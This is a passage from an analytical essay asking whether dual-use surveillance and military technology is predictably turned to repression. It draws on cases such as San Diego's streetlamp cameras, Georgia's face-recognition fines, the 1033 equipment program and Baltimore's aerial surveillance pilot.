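# Dual-use autonomous and surveillance technology: is it predictably turned to repression?

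## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military or security uses. Drones carry medicines to remote places and scout for armies. Facial recognition unlocks phones and identifies people in crowds, and a connected car that reports its position to the manufacturer could also report it to the police. Critics hold that governments predictably turn such technology against their own people. Some expect a country that develops methods of control in war or empire to use them later at home, which scholars call the boomerang effect. Others expect function creep, the spread of a system or its data to purposes other than the one officials approved. Police forces that use these tools reply that the tools help them solve murders.

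San Diego, California, had a small version of this dispute. The city installed thousands of cameras and microphones in its streetlamps to assess traffic and parking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019). Police first used one in an investigation in the summer of 2018, when officers looking for video of a fatal fight noticed a camera in a lamp at the intersection. By 2020 they had used the footage nearly 400 times, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *San Diego's Police Are Using Video from 'Smart' Streetlights*. The cases included murders, sexual assaults and kidnappings, but also illegal dumping and, in June 2020, vandalism and looting during Black Lives Matter protests. So cameras bought to study traffic had become a way to identify people at a protest. It is much less clear that this was repression,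 or that it bears out the critics' predictions.

### The terms

European Union export law, as summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, counts any item, including software, as dual-use if it has both civil and military uses. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026), a paper on simulating populations with language models, applies the term to technology that can bring large social benefits and also do harm. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) accept both senses and add anything that could form part of an improvised weapon. The civil-military sense fits repression badly because a police force that searches streetlamp video for demonstrators is a civilian body using civilian equipment. The definition should therefore include "security purposes" as well as military ones.

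The label also doesn't specify where a technology began. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, trace the history of facial recognition in *The Militarization of Technology* (2025). The US government supported its early development for security and law enforcement, but since the 2000s most key advances have come from the civilian sector, and armies and police forces now adapt commercial products. Governments also encourage companies to make products that are dual-use "by design". Technology therefore moves from civilian to military and police use, as well as in the more familiar direction, from military to domestic use.

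An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts with little or no human direction at each step. "AI system" is a broader term. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) follows the OECD in using it for any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or decisions influence a physical or virtual environment. Software that suggests a match to a police officer is an AI system, but the officer still decides whether to make an arrest. Many systems are autonomous in some steps but not others. Georgia's interior ministry, for example, uses a Russian face-recognition program called Polyface. *Seen and Silenced*, an AlgorithmWatch investigation, uses footage and tender documents to reconstruct how it probably works. In one mode, the program scans a live crowd and holds on each searchable face for a few seconds with nobody operating the camera,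 but officials and courts still impose the penalty.

### The objection to "dual-use"

Bächle and Bareis, in *AI isn't a dual-use technology, it is inherently violent*, reject the dual-use label for AI and argue that digital, networked and AI-enabled technologies carry a particularly violent potential. One of their reasons is the universality of software, which people can use for many purposes, not all of them predictable, and which has long been built into weapons. Another is autonomy, since software can identify, track and engage an enemy in automated steps that no longer require a person.

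This supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. Bächle and Bareis grant that the same technologies can serve medicine, research, industry and education, and a potential for violence concerns what a technology can do, not how often people use it that way. The appeal to universality is also hard to reconcile with the idea that repression is predictable. If nobody can list a tool's future uses, nobody can confidently say which will be the main one, though it may still be safe to predict that some will be harmful.

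They have a stronger case when they doubt that civilian and military technology are separate categories. Finabel (2025), a body through which European armies coordinate, notes that participants in the debate increasingly find the term "dual-use" too binary, and that armies now need so much that almost every area of research could qualify. If so, calling a technology dual-use gives little basis for predicting how it will be used. MIT's *Dual-Use Readiness Model*, a guide for company founders, treats dual use as a strategic choice about which customers to build for. On that view, a supplier's customer list would be a better early sign of repression than the technical design of its products.

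*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that debates about "AI" in general pay little attention to the very wide range of systems the term covers. This criticism applies to both sides. A program that sorts intelligence reports raises different problems from one that nominates targets, and calling them "dual-use" or "inherently violent" does little to distinguish them.

### Repression and ordinary policing

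Repression is coercion or surveillance by a government to deter or punish opposition, dissent or a disfavoured group. This excludes ordinary law enforcement, but the two can be hard to tell apart.

*State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport, 2007), a review of the quantitative research, gives a standard definition of repression. It is the actual or threatened use of physical sanctions, within a state's own territory, to impose a burden on a target and to deter activities or beliefs that officials see as a challenge. Davenport excludes the deterrence of theft and violent crime, which limits the definition to state power that violates rights such as free speech and assembly, due process, or personal security. *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, by Earl, Maher and Pan, uses a broader definition that includes actions that are meant to make activism more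 burdensome or that actually do.

Whether the police work in San Diego counts as repression depends on the definition. On Davenport's account, detectives who look for looters are controlling crime, so long as they respect people's rights. On the wider account, the same searches could count as repression if they made peaceful people afraid to attend, whatever the detectives intended. Scholars already apply the term "repression" to democracies. In *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions*, Zeineddine (2025) uses it for measures against pro-Palestinian protesters in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, though those governments would presumably reject the description.

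Existing law cannot settle what counts as repression, because governments write the law. Large protests began in Georgia in late 2024, after a disputed election and the government's decision to halt EU accession. Parliament then raised the penalty for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari, which is about twice the average monthly income according to Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025). Courts fined one teacher 365,000 lari for 73 alleged instances, though his lawyer said the police footage showed his client standing peacefully on the roadway. The interior ministry calls this traffic enforcement and says it issues fines only when a crowd is too small to justify closing the road, according to The News International's *Georgia cracks down on pro-EU protests with crippling fines*. The Social Justice Center, a Georgian rights group, calls the fines intimidation. It points out that police at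 the scene could check documents and fine people on the spot, but rarely do so at large protests.

Davenport adopts a list of rights that includes freedom from investigation for one's associations and beliefs, "unless clearly connected with possible violations of existing laws". Once standing in the road is a serious offence, nearly every protester has some connection with a violation, so a definition tied to existing law would clear the Georgian police of repression.

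Courts can judge whether a use of surveillance was justified, whatever the government calls it. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered a man whom the Russian authorities had identified and located with facial recognition after he demonstrated alone in the Moscow underground. It found no "pressing social need" for the interference with his rights. The Court's notice of the ruling, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023), stresses that the demonstration was peaceful and had not endangered public order or safety. By that standard, the Georgian fines look like repression and a search for a looter does not. Many cases will fall in between, so it would help to report any count of repressive uses under both a narrow and a wide definition.

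### Can, somewhere, mainly

People who call repression a predictable result of some technology may be making any of three claims:

- **Can:** a government could use the technology for repression.
- **Somewhere:** at least one government will use it so.
- **Mainly:** repression will be its main use.

The "can" claim is easy to establish and is also true of many other things, including telephones and filing cabinets. Errors arise when people treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. San Diego's record supports "can" and, on the wide definition, perhaps "somewhere". The police list, which mixes murders, kidnappings and illegal dumping, does not support "mainly".

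A little arithmetic shows how far apart "somewhere" and "mainly" can be. Suppose that 60 governments buy a surveillance system, and that each has an independent 5% chance of using it for repression. Each one refrains with probability 0.95, so all 60 refrain with probability 0.95^60, or about 0.046. The chance that at least one turns to repression is therefore

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954,

or about 95%. The expected number of repressive users is 60 × 0.05 = 3, which is 5% of the buyers, and the chance that more than half of them become repressive is far below one in a trillion. A critic who said "some government will abuse this" would almost certainly be right. A critic who said "this is a tool of repression in most hands" would almost certainly be wrong, about the same product in the same world.

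These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumptions behind them. Governments copy one another and buy from the same suppliers, so their choices are not independent. In the extreme case, where either all 60 use the technology for repression or none does, the chance of at least one repressive user drops to 5%, while the expected share stays at 5%. Governments also differ in risk. If ten of them have a 30% chance and the other fifty have none, the average is still 5% and the chance of at least one repressive user is about 97%, but a supplier who sells to one of the ten faces six times the average risk.

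If the 5% is a constant yearly risk, about 64% of governments will have used the system for repression at least once within twenty years. Even then, repression might be a small part of what each of them does with it. A claim about "main use" therefore has to specify what it counts, such as governments, searches or people affected. A police force that ran a million searches for stolen cars and a hundred for opposition organisers would be using its system mainly to find stolen cars, but the hundred searches might still be enough to break the opposition. Repression can also be a foreseeable effect, one that a reasonable developer could expect, without being the main use.

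### Why a list of examples is not enough

Most writing on the subject relies on examples, which are poor evidence of whether military technology is mainly turned to repression. If governments turned 10 of 200 military technologies to repression, the true rate would be 5%. A study of only those 10 would find a rate of 100%, even if every case were real and accurately described. This error is selection bias, because the outcome determined which cases were included. The other 190 technologies tend to be left out because there is little to write about, for example, a radio used only for ordinary communication.

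The study by Sania and colleagues compares six AI systems, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. To be included, a system had to fit an existing framework of AI-enabled authoritarian systems and have enough public documentation in English. The study found enabling features, such as weak rules against misuse and the pooling of administrative data for law enforcement, in both democracies and autocracies. These selected cases help explain how such systems go wrong, but they cannot show how often, which the study was not designed to measure.

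Unreported cases bias the rate in the opposite direction, making it too low. Davenport describes how newspapers, a common source for datasets on repression, miss events that are too small to interest a large market or that go on for too long, and drop others when the pages are full. Surveillance is less visible than a baton charge, so newspapers probably miss it more often. AlgorithmWatch reports that the lawyer Nika Simonishvili learned of the face-recognition software in Tbilisi by chance, when a prosecutor mentioned artificial intelligence in court and a colleague told her to be quiet. If the 10 known cases in the invented example were only half of the real ones, the rate would be 10%, not 5%. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

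### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts from a list of technologies that researchers fix before they know how each one turned out. The list has to keep the failures and the uneventful cases. Officials have already compiled export-control lists, but these have gaps in the most important areas. SIPRI notes that the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, contain no specific entry for facial recognition. Purchase records from a given year might work better.

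The test also needs a measure of use, as opposed to capability or official policy. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2024) says that officers consult streetlight data only after a qualifying crime such as a homicide or shooting. By then the streetlights included licence-plate readers, cameras that store passing number plates with the time and place in a searchable database. The earlier list included illegal dumping, so researchers need the search logs as well as the rules. Such logs exist for some systems. Techdirt's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety’s ALPR Network To Surveil Protesters* (2025) draws on ten months of nationwide searches in one company's network of licence-plate readers. With a full log, a researcher can calculate the share of all searches that were related to protests. A collection of alarming searches isn't enough to calculate that share because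 it leaves out the total.

Another way to test the claim is to compare types of government. Wright (2020) found that more dictatorships than ever use digital repression, and that it lowers their risk of protest. These findings concern dictatorships, so they cannot show whether democracies with the same tools behave the same way. Countries that change political direction while keeping their equipment are especially informative. Georgia's interior ministry has bought Polyface software since 2013, and the original purchase included alerts for people on a watchlist, but the mass fining of protesters from video began only in December 2024. This suggests that the political change mattered more than having the software. However, the equipment changed too, because the ministry upgraded the program, removed a cap of 30 simultaneous operators and put dozens of new cameras near the parliament.

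The hardest requirement is an estimate of what would have happened without the technology. The sociologist Jennifer Earl told Scientific American that governments were using plenty of repressive tools before digital ones existed. Cameras therefore do not always cause the repression they are used in. Claims of benefit have the same problem. The City of San Diego (2023) says that one shooting would probably remain unsolved without streetlight evidence, which may well be true but is hard to check.

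In Georgia, protesters kept turning out despite water cannon and beatings, but attendance fell after the identifications and fines began. AlgorithmWatch credits the surveillance system with the decline, and demonstrators' accounts partly support this, since several said they stayed away for fear of the cameras. But over the same months the government also multiplied the fine by ten, banned face coverings and seized the funds that had been paying people's penalties. The cameras might have changed little if the fine had stayed at 500 lari, and the 5,000-lari fine might have changed little if police could impose it only on people they stopped in person. The protests reached 37 of the country's 55 cities. If some of those cities had few cameras, comparing their attendance with Tbilisi's, under the same national fines, would come closer to isolating the cameras' effect.

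## How military equipment and methods reach domestic police

The best-known early account of the boomerang effect is *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), by the Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire. He argued that the Nazis used against Europeans the violence that European governments had long used in their colonies, and that Europeans had excused this violence while its victims were non-European. The word "boomerang" comes from an English translation of his phrase *choc en retour*, which means a shock in return. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt also connected the Nazi and Soviet regimes with colonial rule in Africa and Asia. Michel Foucault told a Paris audience in 1976 that colonial models had returned to the West, which could then practise something like colonisation on itself.

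These writers were explaining what had already happened to Europe. None of them specified which methods would return, by what route or after how long, and a useful prediction needs all three.

### Four channels and the conditions for them

The economists Coyne and Hall, in *Tyranny Comes Home*, try to fill the gap for the United States. They start from the fact that most limits on a government are domestic. A constitution, courts and voters protect citizens much better than they protect foreigners, so officials who intervene abroad can experiment with forms of control that they could not easily try at home. Four channels then bring the results back:

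1. Centralisation. The national government plans and runs foreign interventions, so power moves to it from states and cities, which come to depend on it and check it less.
2. Skills. Soldiers and officials who control a resistant population learn to monitor, search and suppress, and may come to see such work as normal.
3. Careers. The same people later take jobs in government agencies, police forces and security firms, which pay for what they learned abroad and change under their influence.
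4. Equipment. Intervention pays for new tools of surveillance and force, and once the tools exist it is cheap to use them at home.

The career of Ralph Van Deman, an army officer, illustrates several of these channels. The army sent him to the Philippines in 1898, when the United States was taking the islands from Spain. His office there kept files on prominent Filipinos, including their appearance, property, relatives and politics. When he came home in 1902, the army had little interest in these skills, and he lobbied for years to change that. In May 1917, a month after the country entered the First World War, the army set up a military intelligence division under his command. It worked with the American Protective League, private citizens who informed on radicals, opponents of the war and German sympathisers. Together they carried out more than three million investigations in little over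 a year. Investigating people for opposing a war is repression by almost any definition. But Van Deman's skills had been available since 1902, and the government had little reason to use them this way until the war.

Coyne and Hall do not expect every foreign intervention to bring repressive methods home. How many methods return, and how fast, depends partly on whether they suit the home country. King Leopold's regime in the Congo relied on mutilation and murder, which Belgians would have noticed and rejected in Belgium. Wiretapping is easier to import because few people see it. The extent and speed of the return also depend on how much state power judges and voters will accept, and on where officials believe the enemy is. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government feared terrorists inside the country, so it had a motive to use at home the methods it was using abroad.

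Coyne and Hall add that domestic crises can expand state power without a foreign war, that the effects of an intervention may take decades to appear, and that reversing them is difficult but possible. These caveats are sensible, but they make the theory hard to refute. If no method has reached domestic use after ten years, a defender can reply that the conditions were wrong or that it is too early to tell. Coyne and Hall acknowledge that their case studies of surveillance, police militarisation, drones and torture illustrate the theory rather than test it, and that they picked these topics for their contemporary relevance. This creates selection bias, because methods that stayed abroad were left out. Their framework is much more useful for tracing how a method came into domestic use than for predicting whether the next one will.

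### Veterans of the Philippine war

The most detailed evidence on skills and careers comes from Julian Go, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. His main character is August Vollmer, whom American police still call the father of modern policing. Vollmer served in an elite mobile unit in the Philippine-American War of 1899 to 1902, and became town marshal of Berkeley, California, in 1905. Majalla's *The Racist Origins of U.S. Policing*, a reprint of an essay by Go, traces several of his reforms to the war:

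- The army had used pin maps to follow insurgents and find their camps. Vollmer used them to plot crimes, predict where more would happen and send officers there.
- The army had replaced its marching lines with small, fast units. Vollmer put his whole force on bicycles, and in the early 1920s created a motorised unit in Los Angeles.
- He modelled police intelligence departments on the army's field intelligence units, and opened some of the country's first police academies, inspired by the Army War College.

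Vollmer himself linked policing to warfare, calling pin mapping "the art of making war on the map". His supporters in Berkeley were worried about Chinese gangs and argued that the best person to get rid of them would be a man who had fought Filipino guerrillas. His first campaigns included raids on Chinese gambling houses.

Other departments then copied Vollmer. *The Colonial Origins of the UChicago Police* (Go, 2023) describes how he advised police forces around the country, brought officials from many cities to a conference in Chicago, and became the first professor of police administration at an American university. Another veteran, Smedley Butler, had served as a Marine in the Philippines, Haiti and Nicaragua. He ran Philadelphia's police in the 1920s and introduced military-style checkpoints and hundreds of raids. Some police in the Midwest also used the "water cure", an early form of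 waterboarding that American soldiers had used on Filipino prisoners.

Go argues in Steimer (2023), *Imperialism abroad, policing at home fundamentally connected, says researcher*, that police militarise "when they perceive a racialized threat to order". Go (2023), in *Julian Go's "Policing Empires"*, lists the groups that officials saw in this way as the Irish and freed slaves in the nineteenth century, and African Americans, Chinese, Jamaicans and Muslims in the twentieth. In Go's theory, which is more specific than Coyne and Hall's account, returning veterans and spare equipment are not enough, and police must also see somebody at home as an enemy.

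It seems clear that Vollmer learned these methods in the army and took them to Berkeley, but American police would probably have had crime maps and patrol cars by the 1930s without him. Statisticians in France published maps of crime in 1829, and New York's police had a bicycle squad by 1895, three years before the United States went to the Philippines. In his Chicago talk, Go says that police before Vollmer were not mobile or mounted, but his own book describes mounted police in Savannah, Georgia, decades earlier. The torture techniques are better evidence of military influence, since no general trend in technology would have led police to them.

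Much of what Vollmer imported was also not repressive in itself, since a training academy or a patrol car can serve ordinary law enforcement. In *Policing Empires*, a favourable review of Go's book, Higate (2025) complains that Go neglects class and uses "militarization" as a catch-all for military hardware and ethos. If the word covers uniforms, marksmanship, academies and waterboarding, militarisation is easy to find in almost any period, and a link between empire and policing does not establish one between empire and repression.

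The historian Miller, in another admiring review, *Julian Go, Policing Empires*, questions how far back Go's argument applies. He accepts that London's police, founded in 1829, had colonial roots, because Robert Peel and the first two commissioners all had direct experience in Ireland, but he calls New York "more of a stretch". In 1844 anti-immigrant politicians there created a uniformed force with rifles to control the Irish, but voters removed those politicians within a year, and the next force at first had neither uniforms nor weapons. For New York, Go cites the influence of frontier militia and veterans of the Mexican-American War. Miller thinks domestic ethnic prejudice explains the city's nineteenth-century police better than colonial precedent does, though he accepts the colonial influence from Vollmer's generation onward. Even in London, he suggests, the authorities' main worry in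 the early years was agitation for the vote by both English and Irish workers.

American police have also passed their methods to forces abroad. From 1962 to 1974 the US Office of Public Safety, led by former Kansas City police chief Byron Engle, trained foreign police to resist communism. American police experts assisted forces in more than fifty countries during the Cold War, according to Jacobin's *An Empire of Patrolmen* (2019). Stuart Schrader, whose book *Badges Without Borders* covers this period, told Berger in *The Imperial History of US Policing* that the experts relied on practices American police had developed to control African Americans. Other historians saw these methods only as spreading outward, but Gilman's *The Chickens of Empire Come Home to Roost* (2020) explains that, in Schrader's account, foreign forces adapted them to local conditions and the adapted versions then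 came back to the United States. People also moved between the police and the military. *Cops at War* (2021) describes how many police officers enlisted during the Second World War and many veterans joined the police afterwards.

Miller therefore prefers the word "feedback", which Go also uses, to "boomerang". The choice matters for prediction because staying out of foreign wars will not stop the police from using a method that began at home, and researchers who look only at battlefields will miss some of the places where repressive methods develop.

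### Surplus equipment and the 1033 program

Weapons and vehicles reach police more directly. In 1990 Congress let the Defense Department give surplus equipment to police for drug enforcement, and in 1996 section 1033 of a defence act extended this to law enforcement in general. Departments pay for shipping but not for the goods. The program has transferred billions of dollars' worth of equipment since the 1990s, according to Mummolo's *Re-evaluating police militarization*. Katzenstein (2023) notes in *Laundering Militarization* that the goods include armoured personnel carriers and night-vision goggles, but also office supplies and workout equipment. The dollar value of the equipment a department has received is therefore a poor guide to how militarized it has become.

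Two 2017 studies in an economics journal, by Bove and Gavrilova and by Harris and colleagues, found that giving police military equipment reduced crime. The studies soon affected policy. Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, told a police conference that studies had shown fewer crimes, fewer assaults on officers and fewer complaints against them. The Justice Department also cited the two papers when the Trump administration restored access to equipment that the Obama administration had prohibited.

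Gunderson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*, used detailed audit data to analyse each police agency separately and found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime. The early studies had used less detailed records, released by the government in 2014, and added them up by county, although the equipment goes to individual agencies. Relying on county totals can lead to what statisticians call an ecological fallacy. Suppose a county contains a city with 1,000 crimes a year and a suburb with 100. The suburb's police receive two armoured trucks and the city's police receive nothing. Over the next year, crime in the city falls to 900 for unrelated reasons, while crime in the suburb stays at 100. The county total falls by about 9%, from 1,100 to 1,000, so the trucks appear to have reduced crime even though it did not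 change in the only place that had them.

The federal database also lists only what agencies hold at one moment. A 2014 list would omit ten rifles that a department received in 2008 and returned in 2012. In *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, the political scientist Kenneth Lowande used 3.8 million archived inventory records to measure how often this happens. Agencies return or destroy about one weapon in five within five years. In a typical three months, more than 15,000 controlled items disappear from the inventories and more than 4,000 are added, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). These losses are associated with policing outcomes, so they bias the estimates as well as making them less precise.

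Lowande then found a better test in the Obama administration's 2015 decision to recall certain types of equipment. The Defense Department keeps ownership of controlled items, so it could demand them back. Several hundred police departments lost equipment, and most complied. Some escaped the recall for arbitrary reasons that probably had nothing to do with crime, which made it close to an experiment. Lowande compared the departments that lost equipment with similar ones that did not, and found essentially no difference in violent crime or in officer deaths and assaults.

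This is good evidence against the claim that the recalled equipment was saving lives. It is weaker evidence about military equipment in general, because the recall was narrow. According to press reports at the time, departments returned 126 tracked armoured vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets. Removing bayonets would probably not affect the murder rate. Katzenstein points out that the Obama rules covered tracked armoured vehicles but not wheeled ones, and banned transfers of weaponised aircraft, which the program had never supplied. Departments could also still buy equipment with their own money or federal grants.

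These studies measured crime and officer safety, not repression. A police force could use armoured vehicles to frighten demonstrators without changing either outcome. The findings weaken the usual defence of the transfers, since a city that accepts some risk of misuse would want a benefit in return, but they don't establish that the misuse happens.

Evidence of harm from the transfers has the same weaknesses as evidence of benefit. *Does military equipment lead police officers to be more violent* (2017), in The Monkey Cage, reported on a study of every county in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire. The study found that police with more military equipment killed more civilians, after controlling for income, violent crime and other factors. But it relied on the same transfer records as the studies that found less crime, so Lowande's criticism applies equally to it.

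Mummolo (2018), in *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime*, avoided those records by studying SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that American police first created in Los Angeles in 1967. John Nelson, a veteran of a Marine reconnaissance unit in Vietnam, proposed them after the Watts riots. Mummolo found that the teams made neither the public nor officers safer. In Maryland, police deployed them more often in areas with a larger share of Black residents, even after he allowed for local crime rates. This finding is closer to evidence of repression because it concerns who bears the burden of militarised policing, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to deter or punish a disfavoured group. Researchers might test for repression more directly by studying the protests of summer 2020 and comparing arrests, injuries and later turnout between cities whose police had similar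 crime problems but different equipment.

### The rules on transfers

US presidents have changed the rules on transferring military equipment to police four times since 2015. Barack Obama restricted transfers after police in Ferguson, Missouri, confronted protesters in 2014 with military-style weapons and uniforms. Donald Trump lifted the restrictions in 2017, and Joe Biden restored and extended them in an executive order in 2022. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In April 2025 he ordered the attorney general and the defence secretary to increase the supply of surplus military equipment to local police.

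Attempts to put the wider restrictions into law have stalled in Congress, but the defence act for 2021 bars the transfer of bayonets, weaponised drones, weaponised tracked combat vehicles, and grenades other than stun and flash-bang types. In 2026 these bans, rather than a presidential order, are the main federal limit on what the program can supply. They don't cover most of the equipment that alarmed people in Ferguson, including wheeled armoured vehicles and rifles.

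Katzenstein, an anthropologist who spent time with police in Maryland between 2015 and 2018, suggests one reason why reform has achieved so little. The officers she interviewed did not deny that they were militarised, but they regarded the equipment as necessary preparation for mass shootings, terrorism and other emergencies. They also believed that well-trained, well-equipped units used less force. One young officer told her that the public had asked the police to do a job and so must provide the tools. The argument is reasonable for rare emergencies, and a study of average crime rates can't refute it. But it sets no obvious limit on what equipment police should have, since the officer wanted to be ready for "things that we can't even imagine".

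### From Iraq to Baltimore

The surveillance system Angel Fire passed through nearly every stage that Coyne and Hall describe. Ross McNutt, a graduate of the US Air Force Academy, invented it for the war in Iraq. Its aircraft-mounted cameras could watch an entire city, so when a roadside bomb exploded, analysts could go back through the images and follow the people who had planted it. McNutt then founded Persistent Surveillance Systems to sell the technology to American police.

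The company found a customer in Baltimore, where murders had risen from about 200 a year to about 350 after Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died in 2015 from injuries suffered in police custody. In 2016 its plane began flying over the city without the knowledge of the public, the mayor or the city council. Private money paid for the flights, so the police did not have to request a budget. The plane flew at 4,000 to 10,000 feet and photographed East and West Baltimore, which are mostly Black, once a second.

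Each person in these aerial pictures is little more than a dot, which the company presented as a privacy protection. Katzenstein watched an employee show how analysts worked around this. They started at the time and place of a shooting, picked out a moving dot and followed it from frame to frame, forwards to where the person went and backwards to where the person came from. The map also showed the areas that street cameras covered, and if the dot passed through one, an analyst could look for a face or a vehicle in the street footage to identify the person. The company also wanted to add licence-plate readers and gunshot sensors.

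News of the secret flights caused an outcry, and the company spent the next few years trying to regain the city's support. Baltimore agreed to a public pilot in 2020, again privately funded, which ran from May to the end of October. The planes flew in daylight and could photograph about 90% of the city for up to twelve hours a day, weather permitting. The police could request tracks only for murders, non-fatal shootings, armed robberies and carjackings.

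Two outside groups evaluated the pilot. RAND, a research institute, studied whether it helped police solve cases, and the Policing Project at New York University audited its effects on civil liberties. The pilot's design did not allow a firm conclusion about crime. The trial lasted only six months, during a pandemic, and the cameras could not see at night. The cases with aerial evidence were also not randomly selected, so a difference in their arrest rate might only reflect which crimes happen outdoors and in daylight. The record on privacy is clearer. Supporters had said that the company would store the data for only 45 days and would not track individuals over several days, but Katzenstein reports that neither assurance was entirely true.

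Local activists had sued before the pilot program's first flight. They lost in the district court and before a three-judge appeals panel. The city ended the contract in February 2021, under a new mayor, but the case continued because the police still held some of the data. In June 2021 the full Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled for the activists, eight to seven, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*.

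The majority relied on a 2018 Supreme Court decision that police generally need a warrant to obtain mobile phone records showing someone's movements over a long period. The city argued that its cameras showed people only as anonymous dots and could not follow them overnight. The majority replied that people's movements identify them. A dot that leaves the same house each morning is probably someone who lives there, and police can combine several days of partial tracks with other information. The court therefore held that accessing the data was a search, and that the program violated the Constitution's Fourth Amendment because police had no warrant. The dissenting judges thought that short, anonymous tracks revealed too little for accessing them to be a search, and that the court was depriving a violent city of a tool its leaders had chosen to try.

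Baltimore supports the boomerang theory's account of how military equipment and methods travel. A private company brought a military officer's skills and a wartime camera home to a mostly Black city with a frightening murder rate, which also fits Go's view of when police borrow from war. The case is weaker evidence for a claim about repression. The listed crimes were all violent, and on the narrow definition, detectives who trace a gunman are enforcing the law. But the cameras recorded everyone outdoors, including anyone who marched in daylight during the protests of 2020, and an analyst could have followed a marcher home as easily as a gunman. The planes also stopped flying. Coyne and Hall name the attitudes of judges and voters as one of the conditions for a boomerang, and here a new city government and a one-vote court majority were enough to stop the program. If one judge had voted differently,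 other cities in the court's five states would have had a legal model to copy.

### Drones over protests and emergency calls

Federal agencies have their own aircraft and do not need a city's consent to fly over it. US Customs and Border Protection flies unarmed Predator drones, a type known for its military use in Afghanistan and Iraq, mainly to watch the borders. On 29 May 2020 it sent one to circle over Minneapolis during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. The agency said that federal partners had asked for live video to help them understand events on the ground. The New York Times reported that aircraft from the agency's parent department, mostly helicopters and planes, recorded at least 270 hours of footage over protests in fifteen cities that summer.

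The agency used Predators again in June 2025, over Los Angeles, during protests against immigration raids. It said the drones were supporting immigration officers and other federal police for the officers' safety, and that it was not monitoring activity protected by the First Amendment. The department published aerial footage of the unrest on social media.

These flights are a clear example of function creep, because a fleet acquired for the border now flies over demonstrations far from it. They may also be repression under the wide definition, if seeing or hearing about a military drone keeps peaceful people at home. Nobody has published a good estimate of that effect. Most of the demonstrators in Minneapolis could not have seen the aircraft, and many had stronger reasons to be afraid, such as tear gas and rubber bullets. The drone's military origin matters less than whether the government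 kept the footage and used it to identify people, since a news helicopter with a good camera could collect much of the same material.

Local police mostly use much smaller drones, often commercial quadcopters. They fly them mainly for routine work such as finding missing people, photographing crash scenes, searching for suspects and looking at an incident before officers arrive. Chula Vista, just south of San Diego, began sending drones to emergency calls from rooftops in 2018, and many departments have copied it. The operator can tell officers whether a reported gun is real, or that nobody needs to come. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration began approving such programs much faster, so their number is likely to grow.

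Chula Vista publishes its police drone flights, so the public can check how police use them. Wired's *The Age of the Drone Police Is Here* (2024) analysed nearly 10,000 of these flights. Police had sent drones to minor complaints as well as violent incidents, and the flight paths exposed residents of poorer neighbourhoods to the cameras for longer. Some of that difference reflects where people call the police. But drones also film the homes they pass over on the way to a call, so the footage includes people who haven't called the police or done anything wrong.

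## How public traffic, street and health systems become police tools

Police also acquire surveillance tools from other civilian departments, often without buying anything. A detective may only have to ask for a traffic camera's footage or a health ministry's contact records. Hundreds of publications a year call such changes "function creep", but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had analysed the concept itself. Koops defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system properly does.

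Each new use looks like a small extension of the last, so few people notice when the system has become something different. People can then reasonably disagree about whether the new use fits the system's purpose. Koops thinks the accusation of function creep is useful because it calls for a debate about the change. Koops also links function creep to ratchet effects, in which a change is easier to make than to reverse.

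Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that this treats repurposing as an exception, when it should be expected because designers build systems such as face recognition to be repurposed. Kornweitz also doubts that rules limiting data to a stated purpose, such as those in EU data protection law, can do much to prevent it, because police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override them. If Kornweitz is right, function creep is easy to predict and very hard to prevent, though the evidence is stronger that it is easy to predict.

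The change usually comes in five steps, and something different could stop it at each one:

1. Officials approve a system for a harmless purpose. They could list the uses they forbid, since a phrase like "public safety" permits almost anything.
2. The system keeps data that identify people. If it deleted the data at once, or never gathered them in one place, police would have nothing to ask for.
3. Police obtain the data to investigate a grave crime. A statute that overrides their general powers to demand evidence would prevent this. An official's promise would not.
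4. Access becomes routine. A short list of qualifying offences, and a judge's approval for each request, would slow the spread.
5. Police turn the data on a protest or a disfavoured group. By this stage the remaining options are to ban such searches and have outsiders check the logs, or to switch the system off.

The third step is probably the hardest to resist politically, because few politicians want to tell a murder victim's family that evidence exists but the police are not allowed to see it.

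### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego's streetlights went through all five steps in under four years. In December 2016 the city council voted unanimously to fit about 8,600 lamps with LEDs and about 4,200 of them with sensors. The Sustainability Department had proposed the project, and police took well over a year to realise that the lamps contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune history reposted by PANA, a refugee group that campaigned against the cameras.

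The city's lawyers disputed that police use departed from the plan. The San Diego City Attorney's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) points out that the 2016 ordinance listed "public safety" as a purpose, alongside traffic control and parking, and that the contract offered a service for retrieving photos and video. So the council had approved police use on paper, but there is little sign that anyone debated it. This is an example of what Koops means by a contestable change.

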